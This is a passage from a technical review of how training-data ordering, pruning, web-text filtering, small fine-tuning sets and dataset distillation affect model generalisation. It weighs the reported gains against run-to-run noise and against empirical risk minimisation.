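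Luo and colleagues don't report repeat runs, so the smaller differences may be noise. One reason to suspect this is that the best-last order gained 0.60 points under cosine decay but lost 0.22 when the learning rate was held constant and then decayed. The second schedule gives the last tenth of the data about 2% of the total movement, ten times as much as cosine decay does, so the best-last order should have helped more there. The gain of 1.57 points under a constant rate also came entirely from two sets of science questions, ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge. The combined score on the other six benchmarks fell slightly.

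The loss measurements are more consistent and show the advantage shrinking as the decay becomes longer or deeper. But Luo and colleagues measured loss on held-out documents with the highest quality scores, which resemble the documents the best-last model had just trained on. A model can improve on such text while getting worse on the full mixture, and without losses on the full mixture, we cannot rule out that this happened here. If it did, the model would have higher training loss but perform better on the text that matters, because the training mixture was not a fair sample of that text.

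Their theoretical model does have this property. It has two parameters and $M$ training examples. In the first direction, the examples are wrong by an amount that falls steadily from $L$ for the worst to zero for the best. In the second, they contain only random noise. Minimising the average loss over all the examples leaves an error of about $L/2$ in the first direction, however large $M$ is. A run that takes the examples from worst to best at a constant rate, and averages its parameters over the last $n$ steps, ends up close to the average of the last $n$ examples. Its expected loss is roughly proportional to

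$$L^2\left(\frac{n^2}{M^2}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

which is smallest when $n$ is around $M^{2/3}$. With a million examples, that means relying on about the last 10,000. The order works here because the model forgets the bad examples, and training on the last 10,000 alone would do as well. This makes it a theorem about data selection as much as about order, and it depends on the early examples being systematically wrong, not just noisy.

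Other work also provides evidence for the interaction with the learning rate. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes four runs that tested two learning-rate schedules, each with and without extra curated data in the last 10% of training. Adding curated data gave the best score, 38.10, with a hold-then-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score with cosine decay. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a low-budget model, describes a main run that used Luo and colleagues' combination of sorted data, a constant late learning rate and checkpoint averaging.

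Good data is sometimes most useful before the end of training. *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025) introduces a way to find where to place it. After a run on uniform data, the finished model is tested on the batches from each point in training, which gives its final training loss as a function of when it saw the data. With a learning rate that drops in steps, this curve can reach its minimum well before the end. When the researchers trained separate models with the same high-quality data placed in different tenths of the run, placing it at the minimum of the curve gave the lowest loss on held-out text. Training loss was a useful guide here, provided that it was measured on the finished model and broken down by when the model saw the data. The researchers also used the method to improve a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion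 tokens.

### Ordering problems in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning uses much less data, so trying many orders takes less compute. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma3-4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3.1-8B on 20,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by each of ten measures, in both ascending and descending order. The measures included the number of reasoning steps, the model's own success rate and its uncertainty. They tested every model on 512 problems from each of five benchmarks.

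They conclude that no order is best everywhere. A count of the results in their tables suggests the same. Ascending order beat descending order in 69 of 150 comparisons and lost in 80, with one tie. It won 32 to 18 with Gemma and lost 38 to 12 with Mistral, and the results with Llama were evenly split. When problems are sorted by the model's confidence, ascending order starts with those on which the model is least confident, so it does not always mean easy problems first.

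Jia and colleagues do find large gains in individual cases. When they sorted the training examples by number of reasoning steps, longest first, Llama scored 70.9% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, compared with 62.5% for shuffled examples and 60.4% for shortest first. They attribute such differences to model ability and task difficulty, with stronger models and easier tasks tending to favour the same order.

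This is hard to judge because the tables give only one shuffled score for each model and benchmark, and every curriculum is compared with it. On ASDiv, a set of simple word problems, 18 of Mistral's 20 curricula beat the shuffled baseline, including both sorting directions for most measures. On MATH, a set of competition problems, none of the 20 did. Sorting in either direction may help with easy problems and hurt with hard ones, but the baseline could also have scored low by chance on ASDiv and high by chance on MATH. Only repeated baseline runs could distinguish these explanations.

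Jia and colleagues also compared training-loss curves over 100 steps. Sorting by the model's uncertainty or confidence changed how quickly the loss fell but led to a similar final value, while sorting by success rate changed the final value. These curves have the same problem as pretraining loss curves if, as is usual, they show the loss on the current batch. A run that ends on easy problems will then finish with a lower loss than one that ends on hard problems, even if the models are equally good.

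### Choosing the best of many noisy runs

Wu and colleagues allowed for luck when comparing 180 schedules, but luck also matters when a study compares only a few. Suppose six recipes are equally good, and each measured accuracy differs from the true value by random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. On average, the best score will be $1.27\sigma$ above the true value and the worst $1.27\sigma$ below it, so the gap between them will be about $2.5\sigma$ even though the recipes are equally good. With 20 recipes, the gap grows to about $3.7\sigma$.

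A score near 60% on 512 problems has a sampling error of about 2.2 percentage points. If that were the only noise and each score came from a fresh set of problems, the best and worst of 20 equally good curricula would typically differ by about 8 points. Llama's 20 scores on GSM8K spanned 14 points, while Mistral's 20 scores on MathBench, another benchmark in the study, spanned only 5. Because all the models answered the same problems, 8 points overestimates the spread from sampling error, but it leaves out the randomness of training, which can be larger.

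Chen and colleagues measured that randomness in a study of 761 fine-tuning runs on 12 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The main comparisons use Qwen2.5-7B. They estimate the noise in a single run's accuracy at 2.34 percentage points. With that much noise, the best and worst of six identical recipes would differ by about 5.9 points. Repeating the whole search would pick the same winner only one time in six.

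To test the effect of order, they paired up four mathematical skills (algebra, calculus, geometry and combinatorics). For each of the six pairs, they trained the model on 622 problems of one skill and then 622 of the other, in both orders and with three seeds, and added up the accuracy on the two skills. The largest difference between orders was 0.062, for algebra and combinatorics, where starting with algebra was worse. This was above 0.054, the smallest effect the experiment was designed to detect reliably.

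The largest difference did not replicate. Two more complete repetitions of the experiment gave differences of 0.010 in the opposite direction and 0.015 in the original one. Choosing the largest of six differences explains only part of this. If there were no real differences and seeds were the only source of noise, the largest of six would average about 0.032, half of what Chen and colleagues saw. The rest comes from variation between whole repetitions, which was unusually large for this pair. Its standard deviation was 0.036, compared with a median of 0.008 for the other five pairs. The largest effect tends to come from the noisiest comparison, so judging it by the average noise level overstates its reliability. One other pair also changed sign when repeated.

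Order did affect the models during training. Chen and colleagues tested them every 13 steps in the second stage, and the difference between the two orders for algebra and combinatorics swung from 0.11 in one direction to 0.12 in the other before fading. It changed sign at about steps 17 and 43 in all three seeds. The difference also changed sign during training for the three other pairs they tracked this way. Researchers who stopped at step 30 could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from researchers who stopped at step 60, and each conclusion would be correct for that length of training.

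### Interleaving and the amount of data

Shuffling the two skills together worked better than teaching them one after the other. Interleaved training raised the summed accuracy by 0.048, with a gain in all six pairs and in 17 of the 18 combinations of pair and seed. About three quarters of the improvement was on the skill that separate training had taught first and then partly overwritten, so the main explanation is less forgetting. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy and not loss, but a model that has forgotten half of its training problems very probably has a higher loss on the full set. The interleaved model is therefore likely to have had the lower training loss as well as the higher accuracy.

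Doubling the data for one skill, from 311 problems to 622, raised accuracy on that skill by 0.046 on average over four skills and three seeds. This is about twice the gain per skill from interleaving, whose similar overall figure is a sum over two skills, or about 0.024 for each. The gain from doubling was about 0.07 for algebra and calculus but only 0.017 for geometry. If the number of passes stayed the same, the larger set also had twice as many training steps, so some of the gain may have come from longer training.

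The order of blocks mattered much more when the data contradicted themselves. Chen and colleagues split one set of problems in half and wrote the answers as numerals in one half and as words in the other. Over eight seeds, models trained on one half and then the other favoured the format they had seen last much more than models trained on the two halves interleaved. The number of correct answers, counting both formats, barely changed. The effect disappeared when the prompt specified the format.

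## Experiments that discard part of the data

When researchers report that part of a dataset is enough, they may mean any of three things:

- A model trained on the subset matches one trained on everything.
- It beats the full-data model when both get the same amount of computation.
- It beats the full-data model even when both train until more training stops helping.

If a model trained on a subset generalises as well as one trained on the full data, some examples were redundant, which is no objection to empirical risk minimisation (ERM). If the subset model generalises better at equal computation, the full-data model may only have stopped training too early. A better result from the subset bears directly on ERM only when both models are fully trained, because the full-data model then generalised worse despite training long enough to reach a low training loss. The test data must also come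 from the same distribution as the full training set.

### How to score an example

Researchers usually prune a dataset by scoring every example and keeping those at one end of the ranking. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) compared ten such scores on ImageNet.

The forgetting score measures how often a network classifies an example correctly during training and later gets it wrong. The network learns easy examples early and never forgets them.

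Other scores estimate the size of an example's gradient, which reflects how strongly the example changes the network during training. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the network's raw outputs is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the label vector, which is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The EL2N score is the length of this error vector, averaged over about ten networks that have each trained for about ten epochs. If a network gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the label is the first class, the error vector is (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) and its length is 0.37. If the image is mislabelled as the third class, the length is 1.16. Keeping the highest-scoring examples therefore keeps mislabelled images as well as informative ones.

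A memorisation score measures how much the network's probability for the correct label rises when the example is in the training set. It worked well on ImageNet but takes a lot of computation. Sorscher and colleagues proposed an alternative that needs less computation and no labels. They used a network trained without labels to turn each image into a list of features, grouped the images into clusters, and scored each image by its distance from the nearest cluster centre, or prototype. Unusual images tend to score higher than images that resemble many others.

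### Pruning and scaling laws

Test error usually falls as a power of the number of training examples, so slowly that going from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. To find out whether well-chosen examples could do better, Sorscher and colleagues analysed a linear classifier trained on correctly labelled examples, keeping only those in the pool nearest an estimated boundary. The error can fall exponentially with the number of examples kept, provided the share kept shrinks as the pool grows. If the share stays fixed, the error eventually returns to the power law.

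The exponential curve counts only the examples kept, not those discarded, so it shows how to extract a very good small dataset from a huge pool. It does not show that training on the whole pool would be worse. The exponential curve also requires an almost perfect ranking of the examples. When the estimated boundary is 10 degrees off, keeping less than 24% of a very large pool brings no further improvement. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

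In experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs, error fell faster than a power law over the range tested. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) disputes that this trend can continue, arguing that score-based pruning generally fails once 30% or less of the data remain, which is where the largest savings would have to come from.

In the main ImageNet result, training on the best 80% of the images gave about the same accuracy as training on all of them, and only a few of the scores for choosing images did even that well. Pruning with any of the scores also made the classes more unequal in size, which hurt accuracy, so Sorscher and colleagues had to partly rebalance the classes. Smaller datasets allow more pruning. Earlier work with EL2N had discarded half of CIFAR-10 and a quarter of CIFAR-100 without losing accuracy.

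Fine-tuning allowed the heaviest pruning. An image model already trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet, did at least as well after fine-tuning on a chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it. But the CIFAR-10 images were a small addition to the model's earlier training data, so the result is weak evidence of how much data image classification needs from scratch.

Training length complicates comparisons between pruned and full datasets. If the number of passes stays the same, a run on half the data takes half as many steps, which can make the subset look worse than it is. Sorscher and colleagues found that pruned runs often improved when trained for as many steps as the full run, although the improvement levelled off before that point. Matching the number of steps, however, removes the saving in computation that motivated the pruning.

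### Choosing examples during training

Pruning once, before training, cannot take account of what the network has already learned. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, choose again at every step. Their method, RHO-LOSS, first trains a small model on held-out data. It then draws a large random batch, scores each example, and trains on the tenth with the highest scores. The score is

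$$L(y \mid x;\ \text{current model}) - L(y \mid x;\ \text{held-out model})$$

An image that the network has already learned might have a loss of 0.1 under the network and 0.3 under the held-out model, for a score of −0.2. A mislabelled image might have losses of 3.0 and 3.2, which give the same low score. Both losses are high because the held-out data doesn't help to predict a wrong label. An image with losses of 2.0 and 0.5 scores 1.5. The network hasn't learned it yet, but the low loss under the held-out model shows that it can be learned.

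The score estimates how much training on an example would reduce the loss on the held-out data. Measuring this directly would require training on every candidate. Bayes' rule avoids this because an example helps to predict the held-out data exactly as much as the held-out data help to predict the example. The exact version needs a second model that is constantly retrained on both the held-out data and everything seen so far. Mindermann and colleagues use one fixed small model instead. On handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with a near-exact one, but the method still worked.

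The main test of RHO-LOSS used Clothing-1M, which has over a million clothing photographs with labels that come from the web and are often wrong. Across five architectures, RHO-LOSS needed on average 18 times fewer steps than shuffling to reach the same accuracy. The table gives final accuracies, including those from runs on CIFAR with 10% of the labels deliberately corrupted.

| Data | Shuffled | Highest current loss | RHO-LOSS |
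|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 70% | 65% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 87% | 90% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% wrong labels | 85% | 28% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54% | 42% | 61% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% wrong labels | 50% | 4% | 60% |

Selecting examples by current loss alone fails badly when some labels are wrong, because the mislabelled examples have the highest loss. The comparison between RHO-LOSS and shuffling is less fair on CIFAR, because all the methods trained on half of the images but RHO-LOSS also learned from the other half through its held-out model. The Clothing-1M comparison avoids this problem because its held-out model used a tenth of the same training images.

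The 18-fold saving also counts only training steps and leaves out the computation needed to score ten candidates for each one used. With that scoring and the held-out model included, the saving in total arithmetic on Clothing-1M was 2.7-fold.

The 2-point gain on Clothing-1M is closer to a gain over a fully trained model, since the shuffled runs had 50 epochs. RHO-LOSS avoids examples with wrong labels, so its model may have a higher loss on the full training set, as Wu and colleagues' curriculum networks probably did on corrupted labels. But Mindermann and colleagues used the optimiser's default settings, which do not include a falling learning rate, so some of the gap might have closed if the shuffled runs had ended with smaller, less noisy steps.

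Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) tested this objection on language models in *No Train No Gain*. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT, a model that learns by filling in missing words, for 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card. In every run, the learning rate finished falling exactly when training ended. Many earlier comparisons had stopped the baseline partway through a longer schedule, while its learning rate was still high, which made the new method look faster than it was.

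The gains disappeared against the properly scheduled baseline. After 24 hours, the loss on new text was 2.10 with shuffling and 2.16 with RHO-LOSS. Kaddour and colleagues then ran RHO-LOSS for as many steps as the baseline, ignoring the time spent on scoring. In this 12-hour test, RHO-LOSS had a slightly lower loss, 2.19 against 2.21, but scored lower on a set of language tasks, 77.2 against 77.8.

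These experiments do not overturn the Clothing-1M result, which nobody reran with a falling learning rate. BERT's training data contain little that corresponds to Clothing-1M's mislabelled images, such as a shirt labelled as a coat, because each label is the word that stood in the text. But Kaddour and colleagues do show that the speed-up does not carry over to ordinary text.

### Filtering web text

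Developers of language models discard far more than 20% of their raw data. A common method is to train a classifier to distinguish a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages most like the collection (*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, 2025). Such filtering usually helps. For example, *TBDFiltering* (2026) reports that models did better on eight tasks when trained on 172 billion filtered tokens than on the same number drawn at random.

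*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests BETR, a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to the training questions of chosen benchmarks and keeps the top 10%. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens from a lightly cleaned pool of 24 trillion. Without further filtering, the average score on ten standard benchmarks was 63.3%. A widely used quality filter, DCLM-Baseline, raised it to 64.8%, and using BETR instead, aimed at those ten benchmarks, raised it to 66.5%. In smaller runs, models trained without further filtering needed 4.7 times as much computation to match those trained on data selected by BETR.

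Both models trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the filtered model did not see less text. The "unfiltered" model saw only about 6% of its pool. The experiment therefore compares equally large samples from two different distributions. It shows that the filtered model did better with the same computation, but it does not test whether training on the other 94% would have helped.

Much of the gain comes from moving the training distribution towards the test. On 39 other tasks, the model trained on data matched to the ten benchmarks scored 44.2%, while the model trained on data from the ordinary quality filter scored 46.3%. The trade-off is clearer when the data is matched to a single benchmark. In smaller runs, a model whose data matched WinoGrande, a test of everyday language understanding, scored 72.2% on WinoGrande but 27.7% on MMLU, a four-choice test of academic knowledge on which guessing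 gives 25%. A model whose data matched MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 69.7% on WinoGrande.

A toy calculation shows why this need not count against ERM. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$, and that $\theta=0$ best predicts nine documents in ten while $\theta=1$ best predicts the tenth. The loss on each document is the squared distance between $\theta$ and its best value, and the test contains only documents of the rarer type. ERM on everything gives $\theta=0.1$, with a loss of 0.09 on the full set and 0.81 on the test. Filtering out the common documents gives $\theta=1$, with a loss of 0.90 on the full set and zero on the test. The model with the higher full-set loss does better on the test only because the full set doesn't match the test distribution. Both models minimise the loss on their own training data, but only the filtered data matches that distribution.

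The conflict disappears if the model has two parameters and can distinguish the two types of document. It then learns $\theta=0$ for one type and $\theta=1$ for the other, and the common documents do no harm. This suggests that larger models should need less filtering.

### When the good text runs out

In the BETR experiments, the best share of the text to keep rose from 3% at $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations to 30% at $10^{23}$, roughly in proportion to the fourth root of that number. No text was repeated in these runs, so the larger models seem to have been better at using mixed text.

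Another reason to filter less is that a smaller dataset is repeated more often during training. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studied CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. A standard filter kept the best tenth of a pool of 128 million pairs. After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered data was 7.5 percentage points ahead of the one trained on the whole pool, on average over 18 tasks. Beyond about 450 million samples, the model trained on the whole pool was better. By then it had trained on each pair three or four times, compared with about 35 times for the model trained on the filtered data.

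Goyal and colleagues describe the error after $n$ samples as $an^b+d$, where a more negative $b$ means more useful data. On the $(k+1)$th pass through a pool, they replace $b$ with

$$b\cdot 2^{-k/\tau}$$

so the data lose half their usefulness every $\tau$ passes. Good data start with a more negative $b$, but a small pool goes through its passes faster.

Better settings can postpone the crossover. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared ten passes through a heavily filtered text collection with one pass through the ten-times-larger collection it came from. The repeated text gave better results if they increased the weight decay. For a model with 12.6 billion parameters, doubling the weight decay raised the score after ten passes from 0.489 to 0.523, compared with 0.550 for a single pass through fresh filtered text. The larger collection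 could give better results when there were too few distinct tokens for the size of the model. The comparison used the same number of training tokens for both collections, so it did not test whether a second pass through the larger one would help.

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, took 670 million tokens of Common Crawl, a raw copy of much of the public web, and made five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of the text. They trained models of many sizes for many different lengths of time, and tuned the weight decay, to find how low a loss training on each dataset could reach with unlimited computation. Of all the experiments on web text, this one comes closest to comparing fully trained models.

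Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered text than on the output of any of the five filters. The lowest loss of any run, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered text. With 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered text looked unlikely ever to match those trained with four of the five filters. Mohri and colleagues measured loss on cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic texts, which resemble the filtered data more than the raw crawl, so the test did not favour the unfiltered model. That model had also trained on the full crawl sample for longer than usual and almost certainly had a lower loss on it than the models trained on filtered data, so lower full-set loss and better generalisation went together.

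The models were "fully trained" only in a qualified sense. The loss on new text sometimes began to rise after about a hundred passes, and Mohri and colleagues took each dataset's best result rather than its last, which is a form of early stopping. Their largest models were still improving when the compute budget ran out.

Even adding deliberately scrambled text did little lasting harm. When Mohri and colleagues added documents with the words in random order, a 330-million-parameter model ended up better than without them, as long as the added text was less than eight times the size of the original. A scrambled sentence about Paris and France still shows that the two words are related. The researchers expect real damage from text with errors the model cannot detect, such as many pages naming Copenhagen as the capital of France. In a small check on four academic subjects, however, they found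 that crawled pages supported the right answer to a test question at least ten times as often as they contradicted it.

They also prove a simple version of the idea for a linear model that must learn several tasks with non-overlapping inputs. If the model's rank (roughly, the number of separate patterns it can hold) is at least the number of tasks, a junk task does no harm. If the rank is lower, the model cannot hold every task and can use its limited capacity on junk. This fits Kolossov and colleagues' result that discarding data never helps a well-specified model.

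Filtering is still useful when computation is limited, as it is today. The larger the collection, the more passes over the unfiltered text a model needs before that text outperforms the filtered text. For a 1-billion-parameter model and one of the standard filters, the number rose from about one pass with 670 million tokens to about ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues extrapolate that the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens would outperform that filter at around $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs.

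### A thousand reasoning problems

The most striking claims for small datasets concern fine-tuning for mathematics. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, cut a pool of 59,000 problems with worked solutions to 1,000, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) likewise relied on a small, carefully chosen set. Both tested on AIME, an American school competition. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, looked separately at its hard questions and concluded that the size of the dataset still matters. Dohmatob and colleagues collected the published scores, all for versions of one base model, Qwen2.5-32B:

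| Fine-tuning examples | AIME 2024, average | Hard AIME questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 chosen from the s1 pool | 56.7% | |
| 59,000, the whole s1 pool | 53.3% | |
| 1,000 from OpenR1-Math | | 28.4% |
| 2,000 | | 35.4% |
| 10,000 | | 52.1% |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker) | 50.2% | 47.9% |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2) | | 64.9% |

On AIME 2024, training on 1,000 selected examples at most matched training on the full pool of 59,000. The s1 model, trained on the 1,000, scored 56.7%, and the model trained on the full pool scored 53.3%. The test has 30 questions, so the difference is 17 correct answers against 16, and the sampling error of such a score is about 9 percentage points. The 56.7% also depended on "budget forcing", which makes the model reason for longer before it answers. Without it, the s1 model scored 50%, below the model trained on the full pool.

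A match is still remarkable, but the base model explains much of it. Qwen2.5-32B had already been trained on an enormous amount of text, including mathematics, so a thousand worked solutions can show it how to lay out a long argument without having to teach it algebra. Choosing difficult problems probably also made the training data more like a competition such as AIME, much as BETR made web text more like its benchmarks.

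On the hard questions, larger datasets mostly gave better results, although one with 10,000 examples beat one with 114,000. Size cannot explain that exception, but the datasets also differ in their problems and in the source of their worked solutions, so comparing them tests the quality of the solutions as well as the number. The hard questions are also only part of a 30-question test. Sun and colleagues averaged eight attempts at each question, which reduces random variation in the answers but does not add questions.

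Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast with their theory of when to keep hard examples. They argue that the base model is strong on typical questions and weak on the hardest ones, so it needs more data only for the hardest. This may be right, but testing it would require nested subsets of a single pool, with solutions from a single source, several training runs at each size, and a few hundred questions at each level of difficulty.

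## Dataset distillation: how it works, what it achieves and what it shows

Dataset distillation can create new training examples, such as images whose pixels an optimiser has set, whereas pruning can only select existing ones. A tiny synthetic set may therefore be more useful than any real subset of the same size.

Wang and colleagues set this up as a problem with two levels. An inner loop trains a network on the synthetic set $S$ and returns the weights $\theta(S)$. An outer loop measures that network's loss on the real training data and changes $S$ to lower it:

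$$\min_S\;\hat R_n\big(\theta(S)\big)$$

Here $\hat R_n$ is the ordinary training loss on all $n$ real examples. Choosing $S$ is an indirect way of choosing weights, so no choice of $S$ can bring the training loss below the minimum that ERM searches for directly. A network trained on distilled data could still generalise better than the ERM minimiser, because training on a small $S$ can produce only some of the possible weights, and that restriction might act as a regulariser. But this would be a side effect, because distillation selects $S$ only for lower training loss.

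### Three points in one

A regression with a single weight shows what perfect distillation looks like. The model is $y=\theta x$, the training points are $(1,1)$, $(2,3)$ and $(3,2)$, and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Its gradient is

$$1(\theta-1)+2(2\theta-3)+3(3\theta-2)=14\theta-13$$

Now take the single synthetic point $(\sqrt{14},\,13/\sqrt{14})$, which is roughly $(3.74,\,3.47)$. Its gradient is

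$$\sqrt{14}\left(\sqrt{14}\,\theta-\frac{13}{\sqrt{14}}\right)=14\theta-13$$

The two gradients are equal at every $\theta$, so gradient descent follows the same path on one point as on three, from any starting value and at any step size, and ends at $\theta=13/14\approx0.929$.

Distillation targets the slope that ERM gives on the full data, 13/14, not the true slope, so the distilled point also reproduces ERM's error. If the true slope is 1, both estimates are too low by 0.071. Training on the real point $(1,1)$ alone would give 1, but nobody could pick that point without already knowing the true slope, as with the lucky subsets in the theorems on data selection.

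As with a pruned subset, the loss on the synthetic point alone is uninformative. At $\theta=13/14$ the synthetic loss is zero, while the loss on the three real points is 0.96.

This example works because the gradient is a straight line, which two numbers describe, and a point has two coordinates. With more inputs, one point is no longer enough. Wang and colleagues prove that for one gradient step to reach the minimum of a linear regression from any starting weights, the synthetic set needs at least as many examples as there are input features. For the small colour images in CIFAR-10, that means at least 3,072 examples. In a deep network, the gradient is a complicated function of all the weights, so a few images can imitate the full dataset only roughly, and only near some weights.

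### Backpropagation through training

The most direct method treats the whole inner loop as one long calculation. The network starts from some weights and takes a few gradient steps on the synthetic images, then its loss is measured on a batch of real ones. Applying the chain rule backwards through those steps gives the effect of each synthetic pixel on that loss. The outer loop changes the pixels to reduce the loss, then repeats the process. Wang and colleagues adjust the learning rate in the same way.

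In the regression example, suppose the synthetic point has $x=1$ and an adjustable label $\tilde y$, training starts at $\theta=0$, and the inner loop takes one step of size 0.5, which gives $\theta=0.5\,\tilde y$. At $\tilde y=0$, the slope of the real loss with respect to $\tilde y$ is −6.5, so the outer loop raises the label until $\tilde y\approx1.86$, which gives $\theta=13/14$.

That label works only from the chosen start. A run that starts at $\theta=1$ and takes the same step on the same point ends at $\theta=1.43$, which raises the loss on the three real points from 1.00 to 2.71. A label of 13/14 with a step size of 1 reaches the minimum from every start. To find solutions like this for networks, Wang and colleagues average the outer loss over many random starting weights.

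The method takes more memory and computation as the inner loop gets longer, because the chain rule uses the intermediate results of every step. Long inner loops are also unstable.

### Matching gradients and trajectories

Gradient matching avoids differentiating through a long chain of training steps. At the network's current weights, it computes one gradient from real images of a class and another from synthetic images of that class, then changes the synthetic pixels to bring the two gradients closer. The network trains a little further and the comparison repeats, so that the gradients match across a range of weights. In a linear or convolutional layer, the gradient combines the layer's input features with the error at its output. *Dataset Condensation via Efficient Synthetic-Data Parameterization* (2022) therefore interprets gradient matching as a comparison of average features that gives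 more weight to those with a strong effect on the loss.

The synthetic gradient is never exactly right, and over hundreds of steps the small errors can add up. Cazenavette, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Dataset Distillation by Matching Training Trajectories*, match many steps at once instead:

1. Train many networks on the real data and save each one's weights after every epoch. These sequences of weights are the "expert trajectories".
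2. Pick one of them at random, and copy its weights $\theta^*_t$ from some point $t$ into a student network.
3. Train the student for $N$ steps on the synthetic images, which gives the weights $\hat\theta_{t+N}$.
4. Compare these with the expert's weights after a much larger number of steps, $M$, on real data.
5. Change the synthetic pixels, and the student's learning rate, to reduce the distance.

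The distance is

$$\frac{\lVert\hat\theta_{t+N}-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta^*_t-\theta^*_{t+M}\rVert^2}$$

It is 0 if the student lands exactly on the expert's weights, and 1 if it ends up as far away as it began.

Both methods imitate a network that is minimising the training loss, although neither uses that loss as its outer objective. Cazenavette and colleagues describe the performance of a network trained on the full dataset as the "theoretical upper bound" for distillation. The imitation requires a lot of computation and storage. For CIFAR, they trained 200 experts and stored about 60 megabytes of weights for each, in total roughly 80 times the size of the uncompressed images.

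### Starting weights, set size and architecture

Wang and colleagues trained a network on ten synthetic digits, which raised its accuracy on MNIST from 13% to 94% in three gradient steps. The digits looked like noise and worked for one particular set of starting weights. With random starting weights, even 100 distilled images gave an average accuracy of only 79.5%, with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between networks. Training on 100 randomly chosen real digits gave 68.6%. Wang and colleagues got 92.2% with a much older method, in which they grouped the real digits into 100 clusters and labelled each test digit according to the nearest cluster centres.

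On CIFAR-10, training on 100 distilled images gave 54.0% accuracy with fixed starting weights and 36.8% with random ones, compared with about 80% for the full dataset. Known starting weights helped most when they were good. When training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, one distilled image for each of 200 bird species gave 38.8% accuracy, close to the 41.2% from fine-tuning on the full set of bird photographs.

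Trajectory matching considerably raised the scores for random starting weights. The table gives test accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a small convolutional network. The last column shows results for a later version of the method, from *Towards Lossless Dataset Distillation via Difficulty-Aligned Trajectory Matching* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2023). The figures for random images come from the same paper.

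| Images per class | Random real images | Trajectory matching | Difficulty-aligned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.4% | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 65.3% | 66.8% |
| 50 | 50.6% | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| 500 | 73.2% | worse than random | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 78.4% | worse than random | 85.5% |
| 5,000 (full set) | 84.8% | | |

With 50 images per class, 1% of the data, a model trained on a set distilled by trajectory matching scores 21 points higher than one trained on a random subset, but 13 points lower than one trained on the full dataset. The compression is impressive, but these results give no reason to prefer the small set when the full one is available.

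The images also depend on the network used to make them. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled ten images per class with their small convolutional network and then trained other architectures on them. Accuracy fell from 64.3% with the original network to 50.3% with a VGG network, 46.4% with a ResNet and 34.2% with AlexNet. This drop of 14 to 30 points means that a large part of the benefit was specific to the original network, whereas real photographs are not tied to one architecture in this way. Cazenavette and colleagues still concluded that the images do not overfit much to one architecture, because most rival methods did worse on the other networks.

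### Parity with the full dataset

Guo and colleagues noticed that ordinary trajectory matching stops helping as the synthetic set grows, and eventually makes the images worse than the real ones it started from. They attribute this to networks learning easy patterns early in training and hard ones later. Matching the early part of an expert's trajectory therefore puts easy patterns into the images, which is best when the set is small. A larger set can also represent unusual examples, so it should be matched to the later part. Sorscher and colleagues had already found the same rule in pruning, where small subsets should keep easy examples and large ones hard examples.

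Choosing the part of the training trajectory to suit the size of the distilled set produced the first distilled datasets that matched the full data in accuracy. Networks trained on distilled sets 20% of the original size scored 85.5% on CIFAR-10, against 84.8% for the full set, and 57.5% on CIFAR-100, against 56.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, networks trained on a distilled set 10% of the original size scored 39.7%, against 37.6%.

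These are the only results in this section in which a distilled set beats the full real dataset, so only they might count against ERM. However, the full-data network trained on hard labels, while the distilled images had soft labels, which began as the predictions of a network trained on the real data and then changed during distillation along with the pixels. On CIFAR-100 with 50 images per class, the choice of trajectory, which is the idea in the paper's title, alone raised accuracy from 48.5% to 50.8%. Soft labels alone raised it from 48.5% to 53.0%, about twice the gain.

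*Rethinking Dataset Distillation* (Dey, Sahdev and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of the images and the labels separately on Tiny ImageNet, again with 50 images per class, a tenth of the data. With hard labels, the difficulty-aligned images gave 29.5% accuracy, compared with 18.6% for random real images. The synthetic images were therefore better than random ones, but their accuracy was still about 8 points below what Guo and colleagues reported for the full set. When both sets had soft labels from the same teacher, the difficulty-aligned images gave 37.4% and the random images 36.9%, so the random images came within a point of full-data accuracy without any distillation.

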